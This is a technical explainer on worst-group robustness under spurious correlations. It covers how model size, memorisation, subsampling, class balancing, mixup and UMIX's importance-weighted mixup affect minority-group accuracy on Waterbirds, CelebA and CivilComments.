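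Without importance weights, ERM's worst-group accuracy stayed below 50% on CelebA and around 56% on Waterbirds at every model size, while its average accuracy reached 95.4% and 95.8%. Increasing model size therefore removed the benefit of the weights, rather than making a good ERM model worse.

Researchers simulated 3,000 examples to find out which properties of the data matter. They put 90% of the examples in the majority groups and made the spurious features much less noisy than the core features (those that depend on the label itself). A small model achieved the best worst-group accuracy, 71.5%, while very large models levelled off at about 45%. Large models did best when the spurious features carried no signal or the groups were of equal size, and small models lost their advantage when the spurious features were less informative than the core features. In these simulations, larger models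 had lower worst-group accuracy only when the majority was large enough and the spurious features had little enough noise.

### A linear model

Sagawa and colleagues explain this pattern with a linear classifier. The label y and the attribute a are each +1 or −1, with a = y in the majority groups and a = −y in the minority groups. Each input has three parts:

- a core feature, equal to y plus random noise
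- a spurious feature, equal to a plus random noise
- N further noise features, unrelated to y or a

The score is a weighted sum of all these numbers, with parameters w_core, w_spu and a list w_noise. When N is large, the noise vectors of any two examples are almost perpendicular. The model can therefore memorise an example by adding a multiple of that example's noise vector to w_noise, because this changes the example's score and hardly affects any other.

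With long training on separable data, the classifier approaches the maximum-margin solution, whatever the importance weights. This is equivalent to finding the model with the smallest squared norm (the sum of the squared parameters) among all those that give every training example a margin of at least 1. Training therefore favours whichever way of fitting the data needs the smaller norm.

A simplified case makes the comparison concrete. Suppose the noise vectors are exactly perpendicular and have length 1, and the spurious feature equals a exactly. If the core and spurious features give an example a margin m below 1, its noise vector has to supply the missing 1 − m, which adds (1 − m)² to the squared norm. The total is

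squared norm = w_core² + w_spu² + Σ (1 − m)²

where the sum runs over the examples with m below 1.

With 950 majority and 50 minority examples, a model that uses only the spurious feature (w_spu = 1) gives each majority example a margin of exactly 1, so it memorises none of them. Each minority example has a margin of −1, so its noise vector must contribute 2 to bring the margin up to 1, which adds 2² = 4 to the squared norm of the weights. The total squared norm is 1 + 50 × 4 = 201.

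If the model uses only the core feature and that feature's noise has variance 1, the feature has the wrong sign for 16% of examples in every group, and many others have too small a margin. At the best weight, w_core ≈ 0.68, the shortfalls bring the total to about 463. Using the spurious feature gives a lower total because it has few exceptions, even though each one adds a lot.

| Majority examples | Minority examples | Variance of core noise | Squared norm, spurious feature only | Squared norm, core feature only |
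|---|---|---|---|---|
| 950 | 50 | 1 | 201 | 463 |
| 850 | 150 | 1 | 601 | 463 |
| 950 | 50 | 0.25 | 201 | 79 |
| 50 | 50 | 1 | 201 | 47 |

The second row shows the effect of group proportions. With 150 minority examples, memorising them is harder than using the core feature. In the third row, at the original proportions, a cleaner core feature leaves so few shortfalls that using it becomes easier than memorising the minority examples.

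The model with the smallest norm uses both features. For the first row, its norm is about 138, with w_spu ≈ 0.83 and w_core ≈ 0.46. The noise features add almost nothing to the score of a new example, so this model errs on about 79% of new minority examples and 0.25% of new majority examples. Its average error in the training proportions is about 4%, compared with 16% for the model that uses only the core feature, so its average accuracy is much better even though it fails on most of the minority.

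Sagawa and colleagues proved a general version. If the noise vectors have squared length of about σ², some model that uses only the spurious feature has a squared norm of at most

c₁ + c₂ n_min / σ²

where n_min is the number of minority examples. Every model that uses only the core feature has a squared norm of at least c₃ n / σ², where n is the number of all examples. The c's are constants. The first bound grows with the minority and the second with the whole dataset.

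Their main theorem covers all combinations of features. It assumes at least 100 minority examples, making up at most 1 in 2,001 of all examples, core noise with a variance of at least 1, a nearly noiseless spurious feature, and limits on the length of the noise vectors. With enough noise features, the maximum-margin classifier has a worst-group error of at least two-thirds, with high probability. With no noise features, the weighted classifier's worst-group error is below one-quarter in the limit of large data. The maximum minority share is about a hundredth of the 5% in Waterbirds, but the simulations and the example above suggest the effect does not require such extreme imbalance.

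A weaker point is the assumption that the core feature is the noisier one. A bird's shape identifies it reliably, but it may be harder to learn than a blue or green background. Sagawa and colleagues acknowledge that the core pattern could be more complex instead of noisier and leave that case to future work.

### Discarding data instead of weighting it

The norm calculation does not include the weights. Showing the minority examples more often changes nothing either, because all copies of an example share one noise vector.

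Subsampling does change the calculation because it removes examples that the model would have to fit. In the last row of the table, it removes 900 of the 950 majority examples. The penalty for using the spurious feature stays at 201, since the same 50 exceptions remain, while the penalty for using the core feature falls from 463 to 47. With equal groups, the minimum-norm model in this example does not use the spurious feature at all, and its error is 16% on both groups.

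The same reversal appeared in the experiments, where larger models trained on subsampled data had better average and worst-group accuracy on CelebA, Waterbirds and the simulated data. On CelebA, a large network trained on a subsample reached 84.9% worst-group accuracy, while the best network trained with weighting, a small one, reached 74.4%. Their average accuracies were nearly equal (88.9% and 88.7%).

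Cutting the CelebA groups to equal size leaves 5,548 of 162,770 training images, or 3.4%. Average accuracy is then 88.9%, 6.5 points below that of the widest ERM network trained on the full set. Sagawa and colleagues describe a tension between using large models and using all the data. Both improve average accuracy, but in their experiments good worst-group accuracy required giving up one of them. A strong L2 penalty reduced this tension for weighted models, though on CelebA a small network still did best.

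### Pretrained networks

These results come from a network trained from scratch and a linear classifier on fixed features, but developers usually fine-tune a pretrained network. *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization* (Pham, Chan and colleagues, 2021) tested image and language networks of different depths and widths, trained with ERM until they fitted all or nearly all the training data. Larger pretrained networks had better worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and MultiNLI, but size made no clear difference on CelebA. On Waterbirds, moving from the 18-layer to the 152-layer ResNet cut the worst-group error by about 18%. Larger networks trained from scratch did neither better nor worse than smaller ones.

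This doesn't contradict the 2020 results, because the models that got worse with size in 2020 were weighted, and Pham and colleagues used no weights. It does show that size doesn't always harm minority groups. In terms of the linear model, larger pretrained networks might supply cleaner core features, as in the third row of the table, but this is a conjecture. Pham and colleagues left the effect of pretraining to future work.

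When the classes are balanced, the effect of model size on worst-group accuracy depends on the balancing method. LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, fine-tuned pretrained networks with between 3.4 million and about 110 million parameters and balanced the classes, which needs no group labels. With a suitable balancing method, increasing network size raised worst-group accuracy by up to 12 points among networks that fitted all their training data, and by up to 40 points among those that did not. With no balancing or an unsuitable method, increasing size had no effect or lowered worst-group accuracy, most severely on CivilComments.

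Most later tests also use models in this size range. For example, *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) fine-tunes ResNet-50 and BERT, which are far smaller than current large language models. Researchers still disagree about whether memorisation is harmful in large language models. *Rote Learning Considered Useful* (2025) cites studies that link it to worse generalisation in logic, mathematics and coding, but also one that found memorised label errors harmless for factual reasoning. These studies concern memorisation in general, so they are only indirect evidence about minority groups.

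### Class balancing and long training

LaBonte and colleagues also tracked worst-group accuracy during training with three ways of balancing classes: drawing the smaller class more often, weighting its loss, and discarding examples from the larger class. On CelebA and CivilComments, the first two raised worst-group accuracy early on, but it then collapsed to about the level reached without balancing. They had deliberately trained for a long time, using about three times the usual number of steps on CelebA. Well-tuned early stopping appeared to prevent the collapse.

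Their explanation is that the model overfits the minority group within the smaller class, such as blond men, because it sees those images too often or with too much weight. Repetition may not fully explain the problem, though. On CelebA, all three methods raise the share of blond men from 0.9% to 2.9%, and the model sees each blond man exactly as often per training step when data is discarded as when the smaller class is drawn more often. Yet only discarding data kept its benefit. Discarding also leaves fewer majority examples to fit, which is the difference that matters in the linear model.

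Discarding data to equalise the classes can also lower worst-group accuracy, as it did on Waterbirds. That dataset has 3.3 times as many landbirds as waterbirds, so equalising the classes leaves only about 56 of the 184 landbirds on water. CelebA doesn't have this problem because its larger class, people with dark hair, is split almost evenly between men and women.

LaBonte and colleagues therefore tried a compromise, discarding part of the larger class and drawing the smaller class more often to make up the remaining difference. This gave the best worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds (81.1%) and CivilComments (77.6%), though on Waterbirds its lead over only drawing the smaller class more often (79.9%) is within sampling error. On CelebA, discarding data until the classes were equal still did best (74.1%).

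### When memorisation does harm

The linear model relies on the spurious feature because it is less noisy than the core feature. In *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024) studied a case in which the core feature always identifies the label, but the model learns the spurious feature faster because it is five times as large. In their simulation, the spurious feature was right for 90% of the training examples.

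The two runs differed only in whether the model had noise features it could use to memorise examples. Without them, the model first learned the spurious feature and classified the majority correctly. The remaining errors on the minority then pushed it towards the core feature, and it classified new examples from every group correctly. With noise features, it used them to memorise the minority examples instead. The training loss reached zero, which left no errors to push it towards the core feature, so it failed on new minority examples.

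They looked for the same pattern in a real network by estimating a memorisation score for each Waterbirds training image. The score is the probability the network gives to the image's correct label, minus the probability it would give if that image had been left out of training. If these probabilities are 95% and 30%, the score is 0.65. Retraining a network for every image would take too long, so they approximated the scores. Under ERM, minority-group images had higher scores than majority-group images.

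They also proposed a training method that adjusts the loss on each example using the predictions of a network that had not trained on it. The method lowered the memorisation scores and made them similar across groups. Its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 88.1%, compared with 72.6% for ERM, although the experiment can't show that the drop in memorisation caused the drop in minority errors.

*Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) uses signs of memorisation in the trained network to identify likely minority examples. Using these examples to rebalance the training data raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 57.3% to 80.8%, close to the 85.8% reached with true group labels.

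Memorisation is sometimes harmless, however. Bayat and colleagues trained models to fit a curve using labels that contained errors. With weak noise features, the model learned the true curve and used the noise features only to fit the label errors, which did not harm its predictions on new data. With stronger noise features, it learned the curve only partly. With no noise features, it learned a distorted curve that passed through every wrong label, and it predicted new data poorly. Removing a model's means of memorising can therefore be risky if some labels are wrong and training continues to a perfect fit.

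A model can also rely on a spurious feature for a reason unrelated to rare exceptions. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, analysed models trained to predict a number with unweighted squared loss. They measured this reliance by keeping the background of an image, replacing the object with an unrelated one, and checking whether the output still varied with the original label.

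Linear regression with more examples than parameters and no penalty does not, on average, rely on the spurious feature. Adding an L2 penalty introduces this reliance. If the core and spurious features are almost identical in the training data, parameters of 1 and 0 give nearly the same predictions as 0.5 and 0.5. The second pair has half the squared norm, so splitting the weight between the two features gives a smaller penalty. Bombari and Mondelli proved that an over-parameterised model built on random features behaves like linear regression with such a penalty, even if nobody adds one. The strength of this built-in penalty depends on the activation function and can be close to zero.

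They also proved that, with enough data, the penalty that gives the lowest test loss lies in a range where a stronger penalty increases reliance on the spurious feature. Tuning a penalty on average performance can thus select a model that uses the background. The penalties that helped in the Group DRO experiments were combined with group weights.

### Telling overfitting from neglect

Low test accuracy on a minority group can mean that the model has overfitted the group or underfitted it. Training accuracy on the same group distinguishes the two cases.

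| Training accuracy on the group | Test accuracy on the group | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | The model has learned a pattern that holds for the group |
| High | Low | Overfitting |
| Low | Low | Neglect |

The wide CelebA networks clearly overfit the worst group, with 100% accuracy in training and less than 40% in test. ERM with a strong penalty on Waterbirds fits the worst group poorly even in training, with 35.7% accuracy there and 21.3% in test. The CelebA network of width 1 falls between these cases, with a gap of 13 points between training and test accuracy, but it still did far better on new blond men than the wide networks. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) reports that ordinary training often leads to overfitting, with perfect training accuracy on minority groups and low worst-group accuracy on validation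 and test data.

Training accuracy has to be measured on the minority group alone. Blond men make up 0.9% of CelebA's training data, so a network could misclassify every one of them and still have an average training accuracy of 99.1%.

A larger weight can help a group that the model neglects but does little for one that it overfits. For overfitting, the methods that helped in these experiments were subsampling, early stopping, and strong penalties combined with weights. Both problems can occur in the same training run. In the simulation by Bayat and colleagues, the model with noise features neglected the minority at first, while it was learning the spurious feature, and overfitted it later.

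## Why does plain mixup not protect small groups, and when does it overfit them?

Mixup became popular because it raises average accuracy. In the original experiments by Zhang and colleagues, it cut the test error of an 18-layer network from 5.6% to 4.2% on CIFAR-10 and from 25.6% to 21.1% on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, the error of a 50-layer network fell from 23.6% to 22.1% in a 200-epoch run. Larger models tended to gain more. On a dataset of spoken commands, for example, mixup with α = 0.2 lowered the larger of two networks' error from 4.6% to 3.4% but raised the smaller network's error from 10.3% to 11.3%.

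Large models are also the ones that memorise minority examples, but none of these experiments scored groups separately, so they don't show whether mixup helps with this. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2022) scored groups separately in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Robustness via Selective Augmentation*, which develops a form of selective mixup. On CelebA, plain mixup raised average accuracy slightly but not worst-group accuracy, and the form of the mixup loss suggests why.

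### Each example keeps its own label

For a pair of examples i and j, the mixup loss is λ ℓ(x̃, y_i) + (1 − λ) ℓ(x̃, y_j). Training averages this over random pairs and random λ. Swapping the names i and j and replacing λ with 1 − λ turns the second part into the first. Neither change affects the average, because the pairs are random and Beta(α, α) is symmetric. The two parts therefore have the same average, and the mixup loss is the average of

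2λ ℓ(λ x_i + (1 − λ) x_j, y_i)

The factor 2λ can be absorbed into the distribution of λ. The density of Beta(α, α) is proportional to λ^(α−1) (1 − λ)^(α−1). Multiplying it by λ gives λ^α (1 − λ)^(α−1), which is the shape of Beta(α + 1, α), and the 2 makes the total probability 1 because λ averages one half. The result is

mixup loss = (1/n) Σ E[ℓ(λ x_i + (1 − λ) x_j, y_i)], with λ from Beta(α + 1, α)

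where the sum runs over the examples i, and E averages over the partner j and over λ. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *How Does Mixup Help With Robustness and Generalization?*, derive this identity as a step in a proof. It holds for cross-entropy and, apart from a constant, for squared loss. No blended labels remain in it. Mixup is the same as ordinary training in which each example keeps its own label while its input moves towards a random partner.

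| α | Average share of the example's own input | Draws in which the partner has the larger share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 86% | 10% |
| 1 | 67% | 25% |
| 2 | 60% | 31% |
| 8 | 53% | 40% |

The last column helps to explain why mixup hinders memorisation. In 40% of draws at α = 8, the network has to predict an example's label from an image that is mostly something else. It can still learn a correct label, which usually fits a pattern that many examples share, but to learn a random label it has to recognise one particular image under a different overlay each time.

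When Zhang and colleagues made half of the CIFAR-10 training labels random, ERM fitted over 99% of the random labels and had a final test error of 44.6%. Mixup with α = 32 had a final test error of 12.7% and failed to match 86% of the random labels. A network that ignored those labels would miss about 90%, since one in ten would match by chance. But mixup left 5.8% of the correct training labels unfitted, compared with 0.3% for ERM. When 80% of the labels were random, mixup left 18.9% of the correct ones unfitted. Nobody checked which correct examples these were, but unusual ones seem the most likely.

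A model trained with mixup can still fit its training data perfectly. *Towards Understanding the Data Dependency of Mixup-style Training* (2021) shows that, under mild conditions, a sufficiently flexible classifier trained with mixup also minimises the original training loss, although it gives an example of a dataset where this fails. The networks trained on random labels had evidently not minimised that loss after 200 epochs.

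### The regulariser

Moving an input changes the model's score, and the size of that change determines what mixup penalises. Take a linear classifier with two classes, labels y of 0 or 1 and inputs that average zero. Write s_i for the part of the score that depends on the input, θ·x_i, and p_i for the predicted probability of class 1. Moving x_i towards x_j changes the score by (1 − λ)(s_j − s_i). Zhang, Deng and colleagues expand the loss to second order in this change, which for the linear classifier gives

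mixup loss ≈ ERM loss + (c₁/n) Σ (y_i − p_i) s_i + (c₂/2n) Σ p_i (1 − p_i)(V + s_i²)

V is the variance of the scores over the whole training set. The constants are c₁ = α/(2α + 1) and c₂ = α/(4α + 2), or 1/3 and 1/6 at α = 1. In a model without an intercept, the first added term is positive for every correctly classified example and shrinks as the scores shrink towards zero. The second term penalizes spread-out scores, most strongly where the model is unsure.

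Zhang, Deng and colleagues also give a shorter formula with a single penalty proportional to V. Its coefficient contains the average of (1 − λ)²/λ², which is infinite unless α is above 1, so the formula does not cover the most common settings in image classification. In *On Mixup Regularization*, Carratino, Cissé and colleagues (2020) reach a related result by describing mixup as ERM on transformed and randomly perturbed data. They show that mixup includes label smoothing (training towards, say, 90% confidence instead of 100%).

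In the two-example classifier used earlier to explain importance weighting, the slope grows without limit under ERM but settles at about 3.5 under mixup with α = 1, because a steeper model would be too confident about blends of the two examples. Mixup therefore acts partly like an L2 penalty. But the formula does not refer to groups or favour the bird over the background. V averages over all training images, and in Waterbirds 73% of those are landbirds on land.

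### What stays the same for a minority group

In the identity, every example's label has weight 1/n, so the labels of group g make up exactly a fraction k_g of the loss, as they do under ERM. Mixup therefore leaves the trade-off between groups unchanged. For example, the labels of the 56 waterbirds on land, among 4,795 training images, make up 1.2% of the loss.

Random pairing makes matters worse for small groups because it mostly mixes their images with images from other groups. The chance that a pair joins two waterbirds on land is (56/4,795)², or about 1 in 7,300. One pass through the data would produce 0.65 such pairs on average, and 300 passes about 200, although the group contains 1,540 different pairs. An image from this group has a partner from one of the two majority groups 95% of the time. But for a landbird on land, the largest group, 73% of partners come from its own group, so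 mixup mostly gives that group new variations of its own images.

Blending also preserves the spurious feature. Suppose λ is 0.7 and the pair is a waterbird on water and a landbird on land. The background is then 70% water and the label is 70% waterbird. These two shares match in every pair of majority images, and 90% of random pairs are of this kind, so a model that used only the background could predict all of their labels exactly.

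Plain mixup does not change the correlation between background and label. It multiplies their covariance and both variances by the same factor, the average of λ² + (1 − λ)², which is 2/3 at α = 1. The factor cancels in the correlation, which stays at 0.87 in the Waterbirds training data for every α.

Yao and colleagues use the same cancellation to prove that, with unlimited data, mixup and ERM give a linear classifier fitted by least squares the same slope and intercept, and therefore the same worst-group error. This equality does not hold for all models. *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* (2026) works through a logistic model fitted to data in which 1/4 of the labels are positive at x = −1 and 3/4 at x = +1. ERM gives a slope of ln 3 ≈ 1.10, and mixup gives a smaller one. The decision boundary stays at zero by symmetry, so in this example mixup lowers the model's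 confidence without changing any predicted class. The paper also describes a model that is nonlinear in its input, for which mixup and ERM differ even under squared loss.

To test how much information about the background remained in trained networks, Yao and colleagues also fitted a simple classifier to predict the background from each network's outputs on Waterbirds. It was right 95.0% of the time for ERM and 94.5% for plain mixup. Part of that accuracy comes from the link between bird and background in the data, but the small difference suggests that mixup did little to remove the spurious feature.

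### Blends of a few dozen images

A model can also overfit a minority group despite the mixing. With 56 images, every blend of two lies on one of the 1,540 line segments that join them, and a new photograph is unlikely to be near any of these segments.

In the previous section's linear model of memorisation, where noise vectors are perpendicular and have length 1, a new example's noise vector is √2 ≈ 1.41 away from that of every training example. It is not much closer to the nearest blend of two training examples' noise vectors, at a distance of √1.5 ≈ 1.22.

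The blends also do not expose memorisation in that linear model, because its score for a blend is the blend of its scores for the two examples. If it fits every original example perfectly under squared loss, it also fits every blend, so mixup rules out none of the memorising solutions. A neural network is not linear, and blends do constrain its behaviour between training examples, but they provide little information about the region around a new example. This argument is geometrical, and the experiments described here do not test it on a minority group.

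### Training for too long

Mixup can also cause overfitting of its own. In *Over-training with Mixup May Hurt Generalization*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 for up to 1,600 epochs, many more than usual, without other data augmentation. With mixup, test accuracy began to fall after about 200 epochs even though the training loss was still decreasing. Test accuracy with ERM did not fall this way on this dataset, but mixup remained ahead of ERM for the first 400 epochs or so.

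Liu and colleagues trace the decline to wrong labels. Mixup gives a blend the average of two labels, but the correct label for the blended input may be different. In the extreme case, a blend of two classes looks like a third, which *MixUp as Locally Linear Out-Of-Manifold Regularization* (2018) calls manifold intrusion. Liu and colleagues prove that mixup creates some wrong labels unless the true class probabilities change linearly between examples.

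To show how wrong labels could produce a fall and then a rise in test error, they analysed a linear model on fixed random features, trained with squared loss. There are too many blends for this model to fit them all, so the wrong labels shift the solution it converges to. In a simplified case where all directions learn at the same speed and the shift is perpendicular to the path towards the correct solution, the squared distance from the correct solution at time t is

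S e^(−2t) + N (1 − e^(−t))²

S is the squared distance at the start, and N is the squared shift due to the wrong labels. The first term falls as the model learns the true pattern, and the second grows as it fits the errors. With S = 1 and N = 0.25, the total falls from 1 to 0.20 at t ≈ 1.6 and then rises toward 0.25, so stopping early gives a better model than reaching the minimum of the mixup loss. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a regression model may not fully explain the curve in classification.

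Several of their experiments fit the explanation:

- The decline started earlier on smaller training sets.
- Random crops and flips, which act like extra clean data, delayed it considerably. They had to train on 10% of CIFAR-10 for up to 7,000 epochs to see the full curve.
- In a small regression task, fixing λ at 0.5, where the label errors are largest, brought it forward.
- Switching from mixup to ERM partway through avoided it, if the switch came neither too early nor too late.

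The decline was not universal, however. On test images with strong added noise, accuracy kept improving as training went on.

These measurements all come from whole datasets with balanced classes, so it is only an inference that over-training harms minority groups in particular. Two arguments support it. First, a minority group is a small dataset, and small datasets reached the turning point sooner, though a network that learns from all groups together may not treat a group of 56 images as it would a dataset of 56. Second, Bouniot, Mozharovskyi and d'Alché-Buc (2025), in *Tailoring Mixup to Data for Calibration*, show that a mixed label is more likely to be wrong the further apart the two inputs are. Mixup nearly always pairs minority examples with examples from other groups, so if images from different groups are further apart than images from the same group, the minority gets more than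 its share of wrong labels.

### Worst-group accuracy with plain and within-group mixup

Yao and colleagues compared ERM with plain mixup and within-group mixup, which pairs only examples that share both label and attribute. The results below are without importance weights or resampling.

| Dataset | Measure | ERM | Plain mixup | Within-group mixup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Worst group | 63.7% | 56.2% | 68.0% |
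| Waterbirds | Average | 97.0% | 81.0% | 88.7% |
| CelebA | Worst group | 47.8% | 46.4% | 58.3% |
| CelebA | Average | 94.9% | 95.8% | 95.2% |
| CivilComments | Worst group | 56.0% | 67.2% | 69.2% |
| CivilComments | Average | 92.2% | 90.8% | 90.8% |

On Waterbirds, plain mixup lowered worst-group accuracy by 7.5 points, almost three standard deviations if the two measurements are independent. The 1.4-point difference on CelebA is well within sampling error.

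The ERM results for Waterbirds and CelebA are probably copied from the earlier paper by Sagawa and colleagues, since they match to the last digit, including the standard deviations. Some of the difference between ERM and mixup could therefore come from differences in training settings. The comparison between the two kinds of mixup does not have this problem, and within-group mixup was 11.8 points better on Waterbirds and 11.9 on CelebA.

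Within-group mixup blends each example with another from the same group, so it preserves the group's share of the loss and the link between background and label. A blend of two waterbirds on land still shows waterbirds on land, but the details that identify either photograph fade. This should make individual images harder to memorise without diluting the group. Within-group mixup improved worst-group accuracy over ERM by 4.3 points on Waterbirds, where the smallest group has 56 images, and by 10.5 points on CelebA, where it has 1,387 images and therefore about 961,000 possible pairs. The larger improvement on CelebA fits the argument about line segments, but both improvements are only about two standard deviations or less. Worst-group accuracy also remained far below the 88.0% on Waterbirds and 83.3% on CelebA that Yao and colleagues list for upweighting small groups without mixing.

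Another experiment supports the view that group proportions are the main obstacle. When Yao and colleagues gave all groups equal numbers of examples, plain mixup did no visible harm. It scored 88.2% on Waterbirds, against 88.1% for ERM, and 88.9% on CelebA, against 86.1%. They do not name the measure, but the CelebA scores match 160/180 and 155/180, and the worst group has roughly 180 test images, which suggests worst-group accuracy. If so, mixup's lead on CelebA is five photographs.

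### Why CivilComments differs

CivilComments is the exception, with a gain of 11.2 points from plain mixup. Yao and colleagues blended pixels on Waterbirds, used CutMix on CelebA, and used manifold mixup on CivilComments, where the model was DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. The arguments about loss shares and pair counts apply to all three techniques, but blending a pretrained language model's representations may distort examples less than overlaying two photographs.

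Training length differed even more, with a maximum of 300 epochs on Waterbirds, 50 on CelebA and 3 on CivilComments. Over-training is therefore possible on Waterbirds but unlikely on CivilComments. Consistent with this, Waterbirds lost the most and CivilComments gained the most, but the three datasets differ in too many other ways for these results to establish the cause.

The smallest group also has about 1,000 comments, 18 times the size of the smallest group in Waterbirds, and toxic comments that mention different identities have much in common. A mixup partner from outside the group can therefore carry useful information about the label. Average accuracy fell by 1.4 points as worst-group accuracy rose, which would also happen if the model simply labelled more comments toxic. Checking this would require the accuracy for each class.

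Another possible explanation is that the spurious correlation is weaker in CivilComments than in Waterbirds. Yao and colleagues report a slightly stronger one, 0.872 against 0.867, but the CivilComments value is hard to believe because it would mean that the identity a comment mentions accounts for about three-quarters of the variance in toxicity.

### Overfitting or neglect?

The table reports only test accuracies, so it cannot show whether mixup made the networks overfit their minority groups or neglect them. There are indirect signs of neglect on Waterbirds. Yao and colleagues drew λ from Beta(2, 2), so in 31% of draws a waterbird on land kept its label while its partner, usually a landbird on land, supplied most of the image. This is a strong form of mixup. Mixup stopped networks from fitting examples with random labels, which minority examples resemble.

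The fall in average accuracy to 81.0% also suggests that the network had not learned the task well in general, if this average weights the groups by their training shares, as is the convention for Waterbirds. The two minority groups would then have 5% of the weight and account for at most 2.2 of the 19 points of error, so the majority groups must have had an error rate of nearly 18%. But if Yao and colleagues took the plain average over the balanced test set for their own runs, errors on the minority groups alone could explain most of the fall.

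Average accuracy rose on CelebA, so there is no sign of a general failure to learn. ERM overfits blond men there, and the gain from within-group mixup suggests that plain mixup left some of this overfitting in place. Each group's accuracy on the unmixed training images would show whether it did. Training loss cannot be used instead, because under mixup it stays high even for a perfect model. Liu and colleagues show that it cannot fall below 0.25 with two equally common classes and α = 1.

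## How are importance weights applied to mixed examples?

Plain mixup leaves each group's share of the loss unchanged. UMIX changes it by multiplying each example's part of the mixup loss by an importance weight. For a blend x̃ of examples i and j, the loss becomes

w_i λ ℓ(x̃, y_i) + w_j (1 − λ) ℓ(x̃, y_j)

If all the weights are 1, this is the ordinary mixup loss.

Han and colleagues compute the weights before the main training starts. They first train a model with ERM and record how often it misclassifies each example, which gives a score u between 0 and 1. The weight is w = ηu + 1, where η is a tuned constant. Each step of the main training then works as follows:

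1. Draw two training examples at random and look up their weights.
2. With probability σ, draw the mixing proportion λ from Beta(α, α). Otherwise, set λ to 0.
3. Blend the two inputs.
4. Compute the weighted loss and update the model.

When λ is 0, the mixed example is x_j and the loss is w_j ℓ(x_j, y_j), so the step is ordinary importance weighting. The constant σ therefore sets the share of steps that involve mixing.

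The weights affect only the loss, so any way of blending the inputs will do. The settings differ a good deal between datasets:

| Dataset | Blending | Range of weights | α | σ | Maximum epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Pixels | 1 to 81 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 300 |
| CelebA | CutMix | 1 to 51 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 20 |
| CivilComments | Manifold mixup | 1 to 4 | 0.5 | 1 | 10 |
| Camelyon17 | Pixels | 1 to 6 | 0.5 | 1 | 5 |

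Han and colleagues argue that a model trained on mixed examples always sees "novel" samples, so the effect of the weights should last through the end of training. Whether this follows depends on how the weights affect a mixed example, which is easier to see after rewriting the loss.

### One loss with a tilted label

Cross-entropy is −Σ y^k ln p^k, where the sum runs over the classes k, y^k is the label's entry for class k, and p^k is the predicted probability. The label enters only as a multiplier, so the two parts of the UMIX loss add up to

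−Σ [w_i λ y_i^k + w_j (1 − λ) y_j^k] ln p^k

The numbers in the brackets sum to w̄ = λ w_i + (1 − λ) w_j instead of 1. Dividing them by w̄ gives a proper label, and multiplying the whole loss by w̄ compensates:

loss = w̄ ℓ(x̃, ȳ), with ȳ = [λ w_i y_i + (1 − λ) w_j y_j] / w̄

Han and colleagues give this form in the RMIX paper. In it, the weights change how much the blend counts, through w̄, and shift the blend's label towards that of the more heavily weighted example.

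On Waterbirds, η is 80. A minority example that the first model got wrong half the time has u = 0.5 and a weight of 41, while a majority example that it always got right has a weight of 1. If λ is the minority example's share of the image, their blends look like this:

| Minority share of the image | Weight of the blend (w̄) | Minority share of the label |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 37.0 | 99.7% |
| 50% | 21.0 | 98% |
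| 10% | 5.0 | 82% |
| 2.4% | 2.0 | 50% |
| 1% | 1.4 | 29% |

In the third row, for example, w̄ is 0.1 × 41 + 0.9 × 1 = 5.0. The image is 90% majority, but the minority label makes up 4.1/5.0 = 82% of the mixed label, compared with 10% under plain mixup.

The tilt depends only on the ratio of the two weights. Two examples with a weight of 41 each keep the ordinary mixup label, and their blend counts 41 times as much. The tilt is much smaller when η is small. On CivilComments, where η is 3, a comment with u = 0.5 has a weight of 2.5 and gets 22% of the label at λ = 0.1.

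### When the two labels differ

Suppose the heavy example is a waterbird on land and its partner is a waterbird on water. Both have the label "waterbird", so ȳ is "waterbird" whatever the weights are, and the heavy weight only increases w̄. This is harmless, and probably useful, because the blend shows a waterbird against a mixture of land and water and counts more than an ordinary example.

If the partner is a landbird on land, a blend with λ = 0.1 looks like a landbird with a faint waterbird over it, but its label is 82% waterbird. Both backgrounds are land, so the label pushes the model away from the rule "land means landbird". But it also penalises a model that correctly ignores the background. If such a model predicted 90% landbird and 10% waterbird, matching the blend, its weighted loss would be about 9.5, when the lowest possible is about 2.4.

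When α = 0.5 and the two examples have weights of 41 and 1, the majority example supplies most of the image but the minority example supplies most of the label in 40% of mixed pairs. About 77% of Waterbirds training images show landbirds, so about three in four partners of a waterbird on land have the other label. The problem is smaller for landbirds on water because about three in four of their partners have the same label.

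Importance weights should not change the prediction for a clear photograph of a landbird, because its label is not in doubt. Mixup, however, creates artificial examples with ambiguous labels all along the line between two images, and the weights determine where on that line the prediction changes. With a weight of 41 on the minority image and 1 on the majority image, it changes when the minority image makes up 2.4% of the blend. The damage depends on how closely real photographs resemble blends made mostly of the majority image. Real birds seldom look like double exposures, so the damage may be limited, but neither paper measures it.

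### Do the weights still fade?

Tilted labels are a better reason than novelty to expect a lasting effect. In the two-example classifier, the negative example is at −1, the positive example is at +1, and the positive one has 60 times as much weight. Under ordinary importance weighting, long training moves the boundary back to the midpoint, 0. With weighted blends, if λ is the positive example's proportion of the blend, the positive share of the label is 60λ/(60λ + 1 − λ), which reaches one half at λ = 1/61. A model flexible enough to match every blend's label therefore has its boundary at −0.97, and further training does not move it because the weights are part of the labels.

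This permanent effect comes only from pairs with different labels. The other effect comes from w̄, an ordinary importance weight on the blend, which has no influence on the result if the model makes the best possible prediction on every blend. New blends don't necessarily preserve w̄'s influence, since a linear model that fits two waterbirds with a large margin also fits all their blends. In a deep network, new blends may only delay the loss of that influence by keeping the training loss above zero for longer.

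Training also uses fewer new images than one would expect from the argument. On Waterbirds and CelebA, σ is 0.5, so half of the steps use unmixed training images. With α = 0.5, about 41% of the mixed images get at least 90% of their weight from one original. So around 70% of the Waterbirds steps use images that come entirely or almost entirely from a single training photograph.

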